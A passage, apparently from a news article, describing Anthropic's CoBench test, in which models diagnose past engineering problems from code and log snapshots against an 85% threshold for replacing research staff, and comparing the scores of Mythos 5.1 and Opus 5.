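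Anthropic has started to supplement those impressions with a test called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and no released model has done so. An AI model marks the answers, and the test covers only one part of a researcher's job. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. But the problems are real, and Anthropic published the 85% figure in August, before assessing Mythos 5.1.
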